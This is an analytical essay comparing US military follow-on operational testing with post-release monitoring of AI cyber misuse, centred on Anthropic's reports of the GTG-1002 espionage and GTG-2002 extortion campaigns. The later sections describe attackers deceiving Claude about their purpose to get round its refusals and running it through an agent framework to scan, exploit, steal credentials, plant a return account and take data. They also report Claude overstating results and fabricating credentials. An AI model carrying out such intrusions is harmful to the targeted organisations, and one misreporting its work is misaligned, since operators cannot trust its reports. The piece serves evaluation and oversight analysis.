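# Follow-on operational testing as a model for monitoring AI cyber misuse after release

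## Tests before release and evidence after it

Follow-on operational test and evaluation (FOT&E) is the US military's practice of testing a system again after the main decision to produce or field it, because upgrades, new threats and real use can overturn the original findings. Companies that build large AI models do something broadly similar. They test a model's hacking ability before release, and some later publish accounts of attackers they caught using it. It is an open question how much evidence of misuse should change the testing, for example when attackers break into networks using a released model that had passed its cyber tests.

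Whether a later intrusion counts against a model's pre-release test result depends partly on why the model passed. Testers may have found it too weak at hacking to matter much, or they may have found it strong and the developer judged that its protections would keep most attackers from using that strength. An intrusion counts against the finding of weakness if the attacker got the model to do something the testers thought it could not do, and against the developer's judgment if the attacker got round the protections. A single case may count against neither if the developer expected and accepted some misuse.

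### What a developer checks before release

A pre-release cyber evaluation tests how well a model carries out hacking tasks. Simpler evaluations give the model a single scored problem, such as finding the flaw in a program or recovering text hidden on a server. More elaborate ones use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model has to break in, move from machine to machine and reach a target. In both kinds, the model usually works through an agent framework, which is software that lets it run tools, keep records and chain the steps of a task. The score therefore depends on both the model and the framework, and a better framework or more attempts can raise it with no change to the model. Testers often remove or bypass the model's refusals first, to find out what it could do for someone who had already got past them.

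A test score obliges a developer to act only if it is tied to a threshold, which is a level of capability at which the developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote an early example in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version set out the protective measures required at each capability level, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those measures in place before reaching the next level. GovAI says such frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy substantially, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has chapters on risk reports and on outside review of them. In principle,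 either a test score or a documented attack could show that a model has reached a threshold.

Safeguards are measures that refuse, detect or block harmful use of a model. They include refusals that developers train into the model, separate programs that scan requests and answers, limits on who gets access, and account bans. Cyber misuse is hard for all of them to handle because much of what attackers do is also the daily work of people who defend networks. A request to scan a company's servers for known flaws can read the same whether it comes from the company's security staff or from an attacker.

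The public learns what developers find after release mostly through threat-intelligence reports. In these reports, a developer or security firm describes attackers it has observed. It typically gives the group a label, says who it thinks is behind it, lists the kinds of target, and describes the techniques and how the attackers used the model. Anthropic's report on the 2025 GTG-1002 espionage campaign is a prominent example. Most of the evidence is in the firm's own logs, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

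### The stages of an intrusion

Accounts of attacks tend to follow a common set of stages. In reconnaissance, an attacker who wants an engineering firm's design files gathers information to plan the attack, such as staff names and the software on the firm's public servers. In initial access, the attacker gets into the network, perhaps with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page.

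The first machine seldom holds the files, so the attacker moves through the network from one system or account to the next, which is called lateral movement. Attackers may install their own remote-access tools for this or, as the US cyber-defence agency CISA explains in *Credential Access (TA0006)*, use legitimate credentials with tools already on the network, which may be stealthier. Once they find the data they want, they gather it (collection) and steal it (exfiltration), in this case by copying the files to a machine they control.

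Real intrusions return to earlier stages and skip others, so the sequence is a rough guide. It is still useful because a model might do most of the work at one stage and none at another, and knowing that an attacker used AI conveys little without knowing at which stage. Visibility also varies by stage. A developer sees the parts of the operation that pass through its model, while the victim sees at most the traces on its own machines.

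MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) say in *MITRE ATT&CK* that it draws on real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at a given moment, such as getting into the network, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

The main list in the catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE maintains, now has 15 tactics, including the five stages above. Comparisons over time need some care, because the April 2026 release split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The catalogue gives investigators common terms for what an attacker did, but it does not measure how well the attacker did it or how much a model contributed.

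### Developmental and operational testing

In defence, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical requirements, and operational testing checks whether it works for the people who have to use it. In developmental testing, engineers test components and then the whole system, often against one source of stress at a time, to find ways it can fail while they can still change the design. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) defines operational testing as testing a production-representative system in as realistic a setting as possible, with an opposing force and with users whose training matches that of users in the field.

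Developmental and follow-on operational tests can give different results, as the US Army's Manpack, a backpack radio, shows. The Army counted on the Manpack's ability to relay traffic for other radios to make up for the short range of the Soldier Radio Waveform, a newer type of signal. In a developmental test at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in January and February 2014, the waveform performed satisfactorily on completed calls, voice quality and data speed. In May, an infantry battalion and a cavalry troop used the radio in three 72-hour scenarios of attack and defence in a follow-on operational test.

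The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests and reports on them independently of the programmes. In *Handheld, Manpack, Small Form Fit (HMS) AN/PRC-155 Manpack Radio* (2014), DOT&E concluded that the radio was effective in vehicles but ineffective for soldiers on foot. One platoon sergeant lost contact with a scouting party 150 metres away as soon as it crossed a small hill. Others had to climb into exposed positions to get a signal. When asked whether the radio was ready for combat, 11 infantry soldiers said yes and 59 said no. In the cavalry troop, whose respondents used it from vehicles, 11 said yes and 1 said no.

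The earlier test, in February, missed the fault because units operated mostly from static positions with good line of sight, nobody examined range systematically, and no soldiers carried the radio on foot under tactical conditions. Its results were accurate for the conditions in which the Army ran it.

Sometimes a system meets a requirement that turns out to be a poor guide. DOT&E's *Manpack Radio*, a shorter account of the same programme, notes that the radio's heat met the military standard for prolonged exposure but still adversely affected the soldiers carrying it. With a day's batteries, the radio weighed 35 pounds, compared with 12 for the one it was replacing.

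Operational tests can be easier on a system than developmental ones. The Manpack averaged 217 hours between serious failures in its developmental test, well short of the required 477, but its main waveform then exceeded the requirement in the operational test. The National Research Council points out that developmental testers may deliberately push a system to its limits, while operational testers keep roughly to typical use.

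An operational test's verdict does not hold for every kind of operation. A 2012 operational test found the Soldier Radio Waveform effective for a company in vehicles, with 40 networked radios per platoon. In a 2014 test, an infantry platoon had 16 radios, too few to relay a call reliably around hills.

Disagreements of this sort are common. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) discusses one called the "DT/OT reliability gap", the difference between a system's reliability in developmental tests and in operational tests. More broadly, DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says that operational test conditions "routinely reveal" new vulnerabilities and failure modes.

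On this scale, a scored hacking problem is close to a developmental test. A cyber range is closer to an operational test, but a tester still gives the model its instructions. It is therefore reasonable to expect real attackers to reveal things that pre-release evaluations did not.

### Where misuse reports differ from follow-on tests

The later evidence arises differently in the two cases, which weakens the comparison. A follow-on test is a planned trial of a known system. Before the May 2014 test, the Army knew which units would carry the Manpack, how many radios each would have and what missions they would attempt. When one commander complained, evaluators could compare the complaint with the answers of everyone else who had used the radio.

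A misuse report covers only the attackers the developer caught, and nobody knows how many others used the same model undetected. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts, or makes each request look harmless, may never enter the data. If an attacker runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware, the model's developer has no logs. The resulting distortion is called detection bias. The attackers in the reports could be clumsier than the rest or just more active, and readers cannot tell which from the reports alone.

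One well-documented intrusion can establish that a released model, with its safeguards running, helped an attacker through a particular stage, which may be enough to refute a claim that the model could not do so. But such cases don't give a rate of misuse, because the total number of attempts is unknown. A few months with few detected cases are also weak evidence that the safeguards are working, since attackers might equally have become better at hiding.

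Uplift, or how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it in speed, scale or depth, is even harder to determine from a report. Measuring it requires some version of the attack without the AI. Defence testers can arrange this kind of comparison. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* describes a 2022 trial of augmented-reality goggles in which an infantry company went on two 72-hour missions with the goggles and one with its existing equipment. The company did better with the existing equipment, although an earlier version of the goggles had met one of its reliability requirements a few months before. A developer studying a banned account has no attack without AI to compare. It can estimate how long a skilled person would have taken, and the estimate may be good, but the developer can't check it against a real attack.

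The operator in defence testing is also a friendly user, whereas the operator in AI misuse is an adversary. The soldiers with the Manpack had good reason to want it to work, and they told the evaluators bluntly when it did not. An attacker conceals the purpose of the work and may lie to the model about it, and the better the system performs for the attacker, the worse the outcome. An attack also tests the safeguards as well as the model, because each request has to get past them before the model's skill matters. A failed attack might therefore reflect a weak model or a strong filter, and the two call for different responses.

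The nearest military counterpart may be the part of the Manpack trial in which an Army threat office jammed the radios to see whether they would survive. But those attackers worked for the Army and their findings went into the evaluation, whereas real intruders do not report their failed attempts.

DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these tests, allows a contractor's employees to take part only to the extent that they would support the system in real missions. With AI misuse, the company that built the model often writes the account of its abuse. This is hard to avoid because the company holds the logs. But the company also decides which cases to publish, and it can choose only from those that were detected.

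Even a planned test can leave gaps in the data. The Army had no working instruments for Manpacks carried on foot, which made up 15 of the 17 in the infantry rifle companies, so DOT&E lacked message data where the radio failed. It relied instead on reports from soldiers and observers, which were credible because physics predicted the same failure. High-frequency signals lose more power to obstacles than low-frequency ones. In a simple model of the 12-metre rise that had cut off one sergeant, the loss was 131 decibels in one of the new waveform's bands and 61 at the older radio's frequencies. A misuse report could gain comparable support if testers repeated the attacker's method on a cyber range and got the same result. That would confirm what the AI model can do, but it wouldn't show how many other attackers already knew.

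## Follow-on operational testing in US defence

DoD Instruction 5000.98, issued in December 2024, now sets the rules for follow-on tests like the Manpack trial. Paragraph 3.3 divides operational tests into five types, which support different decisions.

| Type | When it takes place | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Early operational assessment | While the technology is maturing, sometimes using only documents and early test data | Which risks the programme manager should reduce |
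| Operational assessment | Before full production or fielding | Interim decisions, or early fielding of a limited capability |
| Initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E) | When a production-representative system is ready | Full-rate production or full deployment |
| Follow-on operational test and evaluation (FOT&E) | While the system is in use | Whether its performance has changed, and whether earlier fixes worked |
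| Operational demonstration | During a rapid "middle-tier" programme | Initial production, or the system's move into regular use |

An operational assessment cannot replace initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E) for major weapons, software or business systems. Follow-on testers mainly try to find out what has changed, and without an initial test under realistic conditions they would have little to compare their results with.

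### When a fielded system needs another test

Follow-on testing can revisit any of the qualities that operational testers judge. Effectiveness is whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is whether people can keep using it in the field, which depends on things like reliability, training and ease of use. Survivability is whether the system and its users can withstand an attack, including a cyberattack, and then resume the mission. For weapons there is also lethality, the effect on the target. DoD gives five reasons why one of these might have changed:

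- Someone has modified the system. An upgrade may add functions that testers have never seen in use, or break ones that worked before.
- Its performance has visibly degraded. The design may be exactly what it was on the day of the first test.
- It is operating in a new or emerging environment, as when a radio that worked on open ground goes to a unit in the hills.
- It has a new mission, so users need it for something the earlier test did not cover.
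- It faces new threats or targets. These include cyberattacks and jamming, so a new intrusion technique can be reason enough to retest a system that nobody has altered.

FOT&E may also have to verify that the programme has corrected deficiencies from earlier tests.

None of the five automatically triggers a new test. Under the instruction, FOT&E "supports" the evaluation of such changes, but the instruction doesn't specify how much degradation, or how different an environment, calls for a new test. A separate paragraph leaves that to the programme manager, who must develop metrics and trigger criteria with the test organisations. DoD wants the criteria to be clear and quantifiable, and its examples are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operating environment. The official responsible for a system's budget and schedule therefore has a large say in when it is tested again.

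DoD uses firmer language about systems that change quickly. Testers "will" plan and carry out "more dynamic FOT&E" for systems meant to evolve more dynamically, such as software-intensive and AI-enabled ones. The same applies where the threat changes quickly because adversaries keep changing their cyber methods, so a stable system facing such adversaries would also qualify. The instruction doesn't define "more dynamic" in months or releases. Detailed procedures for AI-enabled systems are in a companion document, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Both documents concern AI inside the military's own systems, though the instruction also includes AI-based threats among those that testers should consider.

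### What makes the result usable

A government test agency must write a plan before every operational test and a report afterwards. The plan states the test's purpose, what data the testers need and why, and how the test's limitations are likely to affect the evaluation. For programmes on DOT&E's oversight list, whose operational testing it supervises, DoD also requires DOT&E to approve the plan before testing begins and agree to any later changes. If testers on these programmes lose or fail to collect required data, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. These rules make it hard to drop an inconvenient measurement partway through a test.

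For software, a production-representative system includes the hardware it runs on, a representative network and the security services that would protect it. Where relevant, the trained operators include cyber defenders, meaning anyone who helps to protect the system, detect attacks or recover from them. Testers therefore assess the system with its defences working. A flaw that defenders would notice within minutes is less serious than one they would miss, and testers can't distinguish the two by testing the software alone.

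The threats used in the tests also have to be realistic. Testers use the latest knowledge from the intelligence agencies, and an intelligence representative sits on the team that plans the tests. The threats should cover what the system is likely to face over its whole life. For a long-lived system, this requires some guesswork about weapons and methods that do not exist yet.

Several rules keep people with a stake in the outcome from judging the results. Besides the limits on contractors' staff, each military department's test agency reports to the head of that service, outside the programme's management chain. DOT&E analyses the available data separately and sends its own report to recipients including the Secretary of Defense, the official who decides on production, the Joint Staff and the defence committees in Congress. A major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E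 has submitted its report on the initial test.

The report does not have to be favourable, however. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, nine years after the aircraft entered service. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead* recounts that DOT&E had found serious shortcomings a month earlier. DOT&E can make sure that decision-makers have the evidence, but they may still approve production.

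### The exceptions for rapid programmes

FOT&E applies to most kinds of acquisition, but DoD lists urgent and middle-tier acquisitions as notable exceptions. Urgent acquisitions meet a pressing operational need in less than two years, while middle-tier acquisitions are a fast route for developing prototypes and fielding new equipment. An urgent programme still needs a schedule and plan for an assessment after deployment, which informs the decision on what to do with the system in the longer term. A middle-tier programme still has an operational demonstration, which testers must run as though it were an initial operational test if the system is going straight into regular use.

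After release, an AI system is more like a programme on DoD's software route than a middle-tier programme, although it may look like the latter because developers work quickly and release early. Programmes on the software route must deliver a first usable version within a year of the money being committed, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. They are not among the named exceptions to FOT&E. Government testers observe the developers' own tests as resources allow, judge which results they can rely on, and monitor new versions as they go live. A new increment may get a full initial test or only an operational assessment, depending on how critical it is to the mission.

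The software route therefore seems the better match. It suggests that a fast release schedule is a weak reason to skip later tests, and even the urgent route includes an assessment after deployment.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed DOT&E's action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that they were concerned the military departments could use the middle-tier exception to avoid certain operational and live-fire testing requirements. GAO's summary does not present a proven case of this.

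DOT&E oversees few of these programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of them. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO figures in a letter to the Secretary of Defense published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

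### MHS GENESIS from first test to follow-on

MHS GENESIS is the electronic health-records system for US military hospitals and clinics. It replaced several older systems, and DoD planned it for about 205,000 medical staff who care for more than nine million people. DOT&E's annual reports covered the system's testing for years, mostly in entries titled *DoD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)*. These tests all took place before the 2024 instruction, but they show the same sequence of initial test, repair and follow-on test.

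The schedule slipped early. DOT&E recorded at the time that the programme manager waived the entrance criteria for the government's developmental test on 10 November 2016, and that testing began four days later. An operational assessment in a laboratory was due to start in February 2017, but DOT&E reported that it ran from 22 May to 23 June. Staff at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State had already been using the system since February.

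The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), which led the operational tests, ran the first part of the IOT&E at three sites between September and December 2017. Staff struggled to manage and document patient care because too few of the system's functions worked. Some providers said they were working overtime and seeing fewer patients because of delays. According to DOT&E's *Military Healthcare System (MHS) GENESIS Initial Operational Test and Evaluation (IOT&E) Report* (2018), the programme office then postponed the test at a fourth site, with DOT&E's agreement, to fix significant problems.

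The fourth site was Madigan Army Medical Center, a larger hospital with more specialties. The programme office closed 118 of the 209 incident reports from the first three sites, and the contractor upgraded the core software. When JITC tested the system at Madigan in June and July 2018, users still completed a smaller share of their tasks than users at the earlier sites had. In September, a red team, which plays the part of attackers, carried out three successful cyberattacks, as an insider, an outsider and someone in between. DOT&E concluded that the system was not effective, suitable or survivable.

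After the test, officials sorted 388 open high-priority incident reports by cause. Software defects caused only 10 percent, while gaps in users' knowledge caused 32 percent and configuration caused 25 percent. Testing the code alone would probably have missed many of these problems. DOT&E recommended resolving the reports in the two highest priority grades before installing the system elsewhere. It also recommended an FOT&E at the next sites to check the corrections and revised training and to inform decisions on further fielding.

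By November 2019 the programme office had addressed 79 percent of the 388 reports, but DOT&E noted that JITC had closed 84 of them (22 percent) and that the fixes for another 223 were still awaiting validation. On 7 September the programme office had deployed the system to four more sites, despite DOT&E's advice to resolve the high-priority reports first. The new sites did, however, let the testers check the fixes in real use.

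JITC ran the FOT&E at those four sites, in California and Idaho, in January and February 2020. Testers watched staff do their ordinary work. The results of the three rounds follow.

| | Three sites, 2017 | Madigan, 2018 | Follow-on test, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of performance measures that users met | 56% | 45% | 78% |
| New incident reports | 209 | 298 | 202 |
| High-priority share of these | 75% | 85% | About 25% |
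| Effective | No | No | For basic operations in conventional clinics |
| Suitable | No | No | No |

DOT&E compared the 78 percent with the 45 percent at Madigan, which gives a gain of 33 points. The gain over the first three sites was 22 points. Madigan offered more specialised care than those sites, and the system was still ineffective in certain specialty clinics in 2020, so part of the 33-point gain may come from the mix of sites. But the sharp fall in the share of high-priority reports also suggests the software had improved.

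The follow-on test confirmed many of the repairs, and JITC closed 80 percent of the earlier incident reports it retested. By late 2020, though, 158 high-priority reports were still open, 114 of them from the initial test. The testers also measured unreliable data exchange with other systems, a problem some users had suspected in 2017. Thirteen percent of data on patients' allergies, immunisations and medications had not transferred correctly from the older records, and providers did not routinely check the transferred data against the old records or with the patient.

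Cybersecurity improved more slowly. In the summer of 2019, JITC confirmed that 9 of 20 known vulnerabilities were gone, but 11 remained and 7 new ones had appeared. In a simulated attack in August and September 2020, defenders had improved at detecting and containing the red team. But 18 of 39 earlier vulnerabilities were still open, and testing found 15 more. DOT&E again judged the system not survivable. Each round of testing found new weaknesses while the programme was still fixing old ones, so the results of a single retest would soon have been out of date.

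The Defense Health Agency, which runs the military's medical facilities, set up a programme called Persistent Cyber Operations in August 2020 to imitate a continuous attack on MHS GENESIS and the systems connected to it. DOT&E called this one of the best ways to assess and improve the system's defences. The programme was separate from the formal FOT&E, but it is probably the closest example in this case of the "more dynamic" testing that DoD later asked for.

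### Late tests and open findings

DOT&E wanted another FOT&E no later than the next major upgrade, then due in January 2021. JITC instead carried out a narrower assessment in February and March 2021, covering the system's training and how the programme managed changes. Congress had ordered it because the 2020 test found the system unsuitable. A scheme that sent experienced staff to help new sites worked well, but many users had no access to it. DOT&E reported that 72 percent of survey respondents rated their training poorly. The system was still not survivable. By the end of July, about 30 percent of its intended users had it.

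The 2020 findings had therefore reached people who could act on them, and Congress did act. But the findings did not delay fielding for long. Deployments had paused after the follow-on test, partly because of the pandemic, and resumed in September 2020 with many high-priority reports still open.

The second FOT&E took place in May 2023 at military clinics and hospitals in San Antonio, Texas. It covered a component for scheduling, registration and billing. It deliberately included no cybersecurity testing because the persistent programme was already under way. DOT&E planned to publish its findings by the end of 2023, but a year later it had moved the date to the first quarter of 2025.

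By then the findings could no longer affect most decisions about where to install the system. The programme office had finished adding the billing component to existing sites in April 2023, a month before the test, and had installed MHS GENESIS at all major medical facilities by March 2024. The test could still help the programme fix what it had installed, a more modest use than informing fielding, which was why DOT&E had asked for follow-on testing in 2018.

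In the same entry, DOT&E asked for another FOT&E, this time covering the whole system, including patient-facing components and overseas sites. The programme office had committed to at least one more. More than four years after the first follow-on test, it was still unclear whether MHS GENESIS as a whole was effective and suitable.

### DOT&E since the 2025 cut

The programme office paid for much of the repair work on MHS GENESIS, but DOT&E kept reporting what remained broken. On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

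Reported figures for the size of the cut differ, although all put the number of remaining civilian posts at 30. A defence official told DefenseScoop that DOT&E had 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. A table in GAO's 2026 report adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025. The letter from Senator Warren's office, whose signatories oppose the cut, cites another GAO figure of 126, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) similarly puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts. GAO notes that one of its staffing charts includes administrative staff, which may explain some of the difference.

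DOT&E has since recovered some of its capacity, with 45 civilian posts in January 2026 according to the same GAO table. The group that assesses cybersecurity fell from 10 posts to 5 and then recovered to 9. The land warfare group lost far more, falling from 19 posts to 4 and recovering only to 5.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO says several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may explain only part of the drop. For programmes that left the list, DOT&E no longer has to approve the test plan or report independently on the result. These programmes may still undergo follow-on tests, but with much less outside scrutiny.

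Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The officers have reason to resent the extra work, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped work on the contract with the organisation that managed the data. However, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

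Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. In August 2026 the letter's signatories said the department was not meeting this requirement and asked it to reverse the cuts. DOT&E had been analysing its workforce and workload since at least June.

DOT&E's findings have also become harder for the public to access. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared in March, signed by Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into profiles of US vulnerabilities.

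The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, and said removing the links appeared to break federal law. The department's concern has some merit, since a list of known weaknesses is useful to an attacker. But DOT&E already put the detailed results of the 2018 cyberattacks on MHS GENESIS in a separate classified report, and the public entry gave only the verdict and the number of successful attacks. Outsiders also need the public entries to trace a finding from one test to the next.

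The instruction appears to have stayed the same through all this. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no amendment to it as of June 2026. In *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), effective 15 July, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still told its cyber-weapons testers to follow the instruction. Changes may be coming, however, as GAO has recommended that testers contribute to a programme's strategy from the start, and as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of the year.

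## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025

Outsiders tracking AI misuse across cases depend on what developers choose to publish, much as they depend on DOT&E's public entries for military systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) is one of the fullest accounts of a single case. It describes a hacking group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

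Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025 that this was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days, they worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

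GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers built an agent framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code with Claude. The framework divided an attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several instances of Claude. It also recorded the results and controlled when the attack moved to the next stage. The group used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software, to give Claude access to hacking tools. Most of these were open-source tools that security professionals also use, and the group's own programming was mainly to connect them.

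### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, target selection, humans did most of the work. Operators entered a target, and the framework then had Claude examine several targets at once. The operators also misrepresented their purpose to Claude, which Anthropic had trained to avoid harmful work.

In reconnaissance (phase 2), Claude catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. At one organisation that the group broke into, it mapped the internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said that Claude sent the operator a list of its findings and waited for the operator to review it before going on to the next step.

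In phase 3, Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and checked whether the code worked. In Anthropic's example, it found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. After the operator reviewed Claude's report and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began listing the services inside. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

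Once inside a network, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to (phase 4). Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised their use, particularly on sensitive systems.

Claude had the most autonomy in data collection (phase 5). Anthropic's second timed example starts with Claude logging in to a database with stolen credentials. Claude extracted account details and created a new account that would let the attackers return. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. Claude's work took two to six hours, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to steal. But Anthropic lists the approval after the download, so it is unclear whether the operator controlled the theft itself or only what the group kept.

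Throughout the campaign, Claude also kept structured records of the services, credentials and data it had found (phase 6). Operators could use these records to resume after an interruption or hand the work over to a colleague. Anthropic lists no human decisions for this phase, but it has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations, which was presumably a human choice.

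Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The timed examples include the minutes spent on review, but there is no figure for the time operators lost on false results.

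### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The operation, which Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as an escalation because people intervened much less often. But the extortionist left Claude some decisions that GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves, such as which data to take. Claude also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Which case was more autonomous therefore depends on whether the term means that people intervene less often or that they hand over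 more important decisions. Their scale is also hard to compare, because GTG-1002 had more targets but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

### Reading the report as a test result

Unlike a military test agency, Anthropic was investigating a crime and could not plan what data to collect. Its report is still good evidence that a released Claude model, with its safeguards running, carried out much of the work at several stages of real intrusions. But Anthropic did not publish the details needed to compare the model's performance in these intrusions with a pre-release score.

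The most basic missing detail is the model's identity. Anthropic names Claude Code, a product that can run different Claude models, each with its own pre-release test results. Without the model version, readers cannot tell which results to check. If testers had found an earlier model weak at hacking and a later one strong, the intrusion would contradict their findings only if the attackers had used the earlier model. The attackers may also have changed models partway through.

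A tester would need to know the group's framework as well as the model version, because a score depends on both. Anthropic outlines the framework but names none of the hacking tools it used, so they could not rebuild it closely.

Anthropic also gives no count of attempts, only the number of targets and an approximate number of successes. Pre-release testers know how many times a model tried a task, so they can calculate how often it succeeded. SC Media uses Anthropic's figures to calculate a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent, but that rate is per organisation, not per attempt. The group may have made one attempt on some organisations and hundreds on others.

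Anthropic also doesn't say where the unsuccessful intrusions stopped. The target's defences may have held, Claude may have reported a password that didn't exist, or Anthropic may have banned the account before the attack finished. A low success rate would be evidence of a weak model only if bans and good defences explained few of the failures.

The report's best-known claim is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic bases this figure on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns, but does not define what it counted. The figure is a share of "tactical operations" in the full report, but a share of the campaign in the company's shorter post, also titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was a share of the campaign's tasks, and also of work that had previously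 required humans.

These measures could give very different results. In a count of requests, a thousand automated scans would far outweigh a decision about which government agency to attack. A pre-release score might instead be the share of tasks a model completed correctly, and an attacker's model could perform 90 percent of the actions in a campaign while getting most of them wrong.

Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. This does not seem to be a share of time either, at least not in the timed examples. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, the operator accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the total time in both. Other parts of the campaign may have needed more human work. Building the framework certainly did, and Klein called it the hardest part of the system, but Anthropic does not say whether its estimate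 includes that work.

The human share of the work could also be larger than it appears in the logs. Anthropic sees only how the operators used Claude, so it would miss anything they did by hand or with another company's model. For the same reason, Anthropic is inferring when it says the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models.

The speed of the requests is the strongest evidence that the group had automated much of the work. Anthropic's shorter post first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person could not type requests even at the corrected rate, but an ordinary script could send them that fast, so the rate alone does not show how much of the judgment came from the model. Anthropic also points out that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text,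 which suggests that it was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a human reader.

An evaluation in which the model works alone might also underestimate what it can do for a skilled operator who catches its mistakes. In the shorter post, Anthropic estimates that the operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, but it does not say how often they corrected Claude or told it to try again.

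Anthropic said its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, though it was struck by how quickly they had developed at scale. It did not present the campaign as overturning those results. In response, it improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse and began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks. It also says it now takes the attack pattern into account in its policies on cyber harm. These are mostly changes to safeguards, and Anthropic's report does not mention repeating any capability test.

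### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers began criticising the report within days, and much of the criticism was about missing indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from or the signatures of files it left behind, which other organisations can search for on their own networks. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, defenders cannot tell whether they were victims of the same campaign.

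The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes at length similar complaints from a specialist who writes as djnn. djnn wrote that threat-intelligence reports typically name the attackers' tools and map their techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, and that Anthropic had done neither. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in a report on suspected Chinese hackers using AI. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

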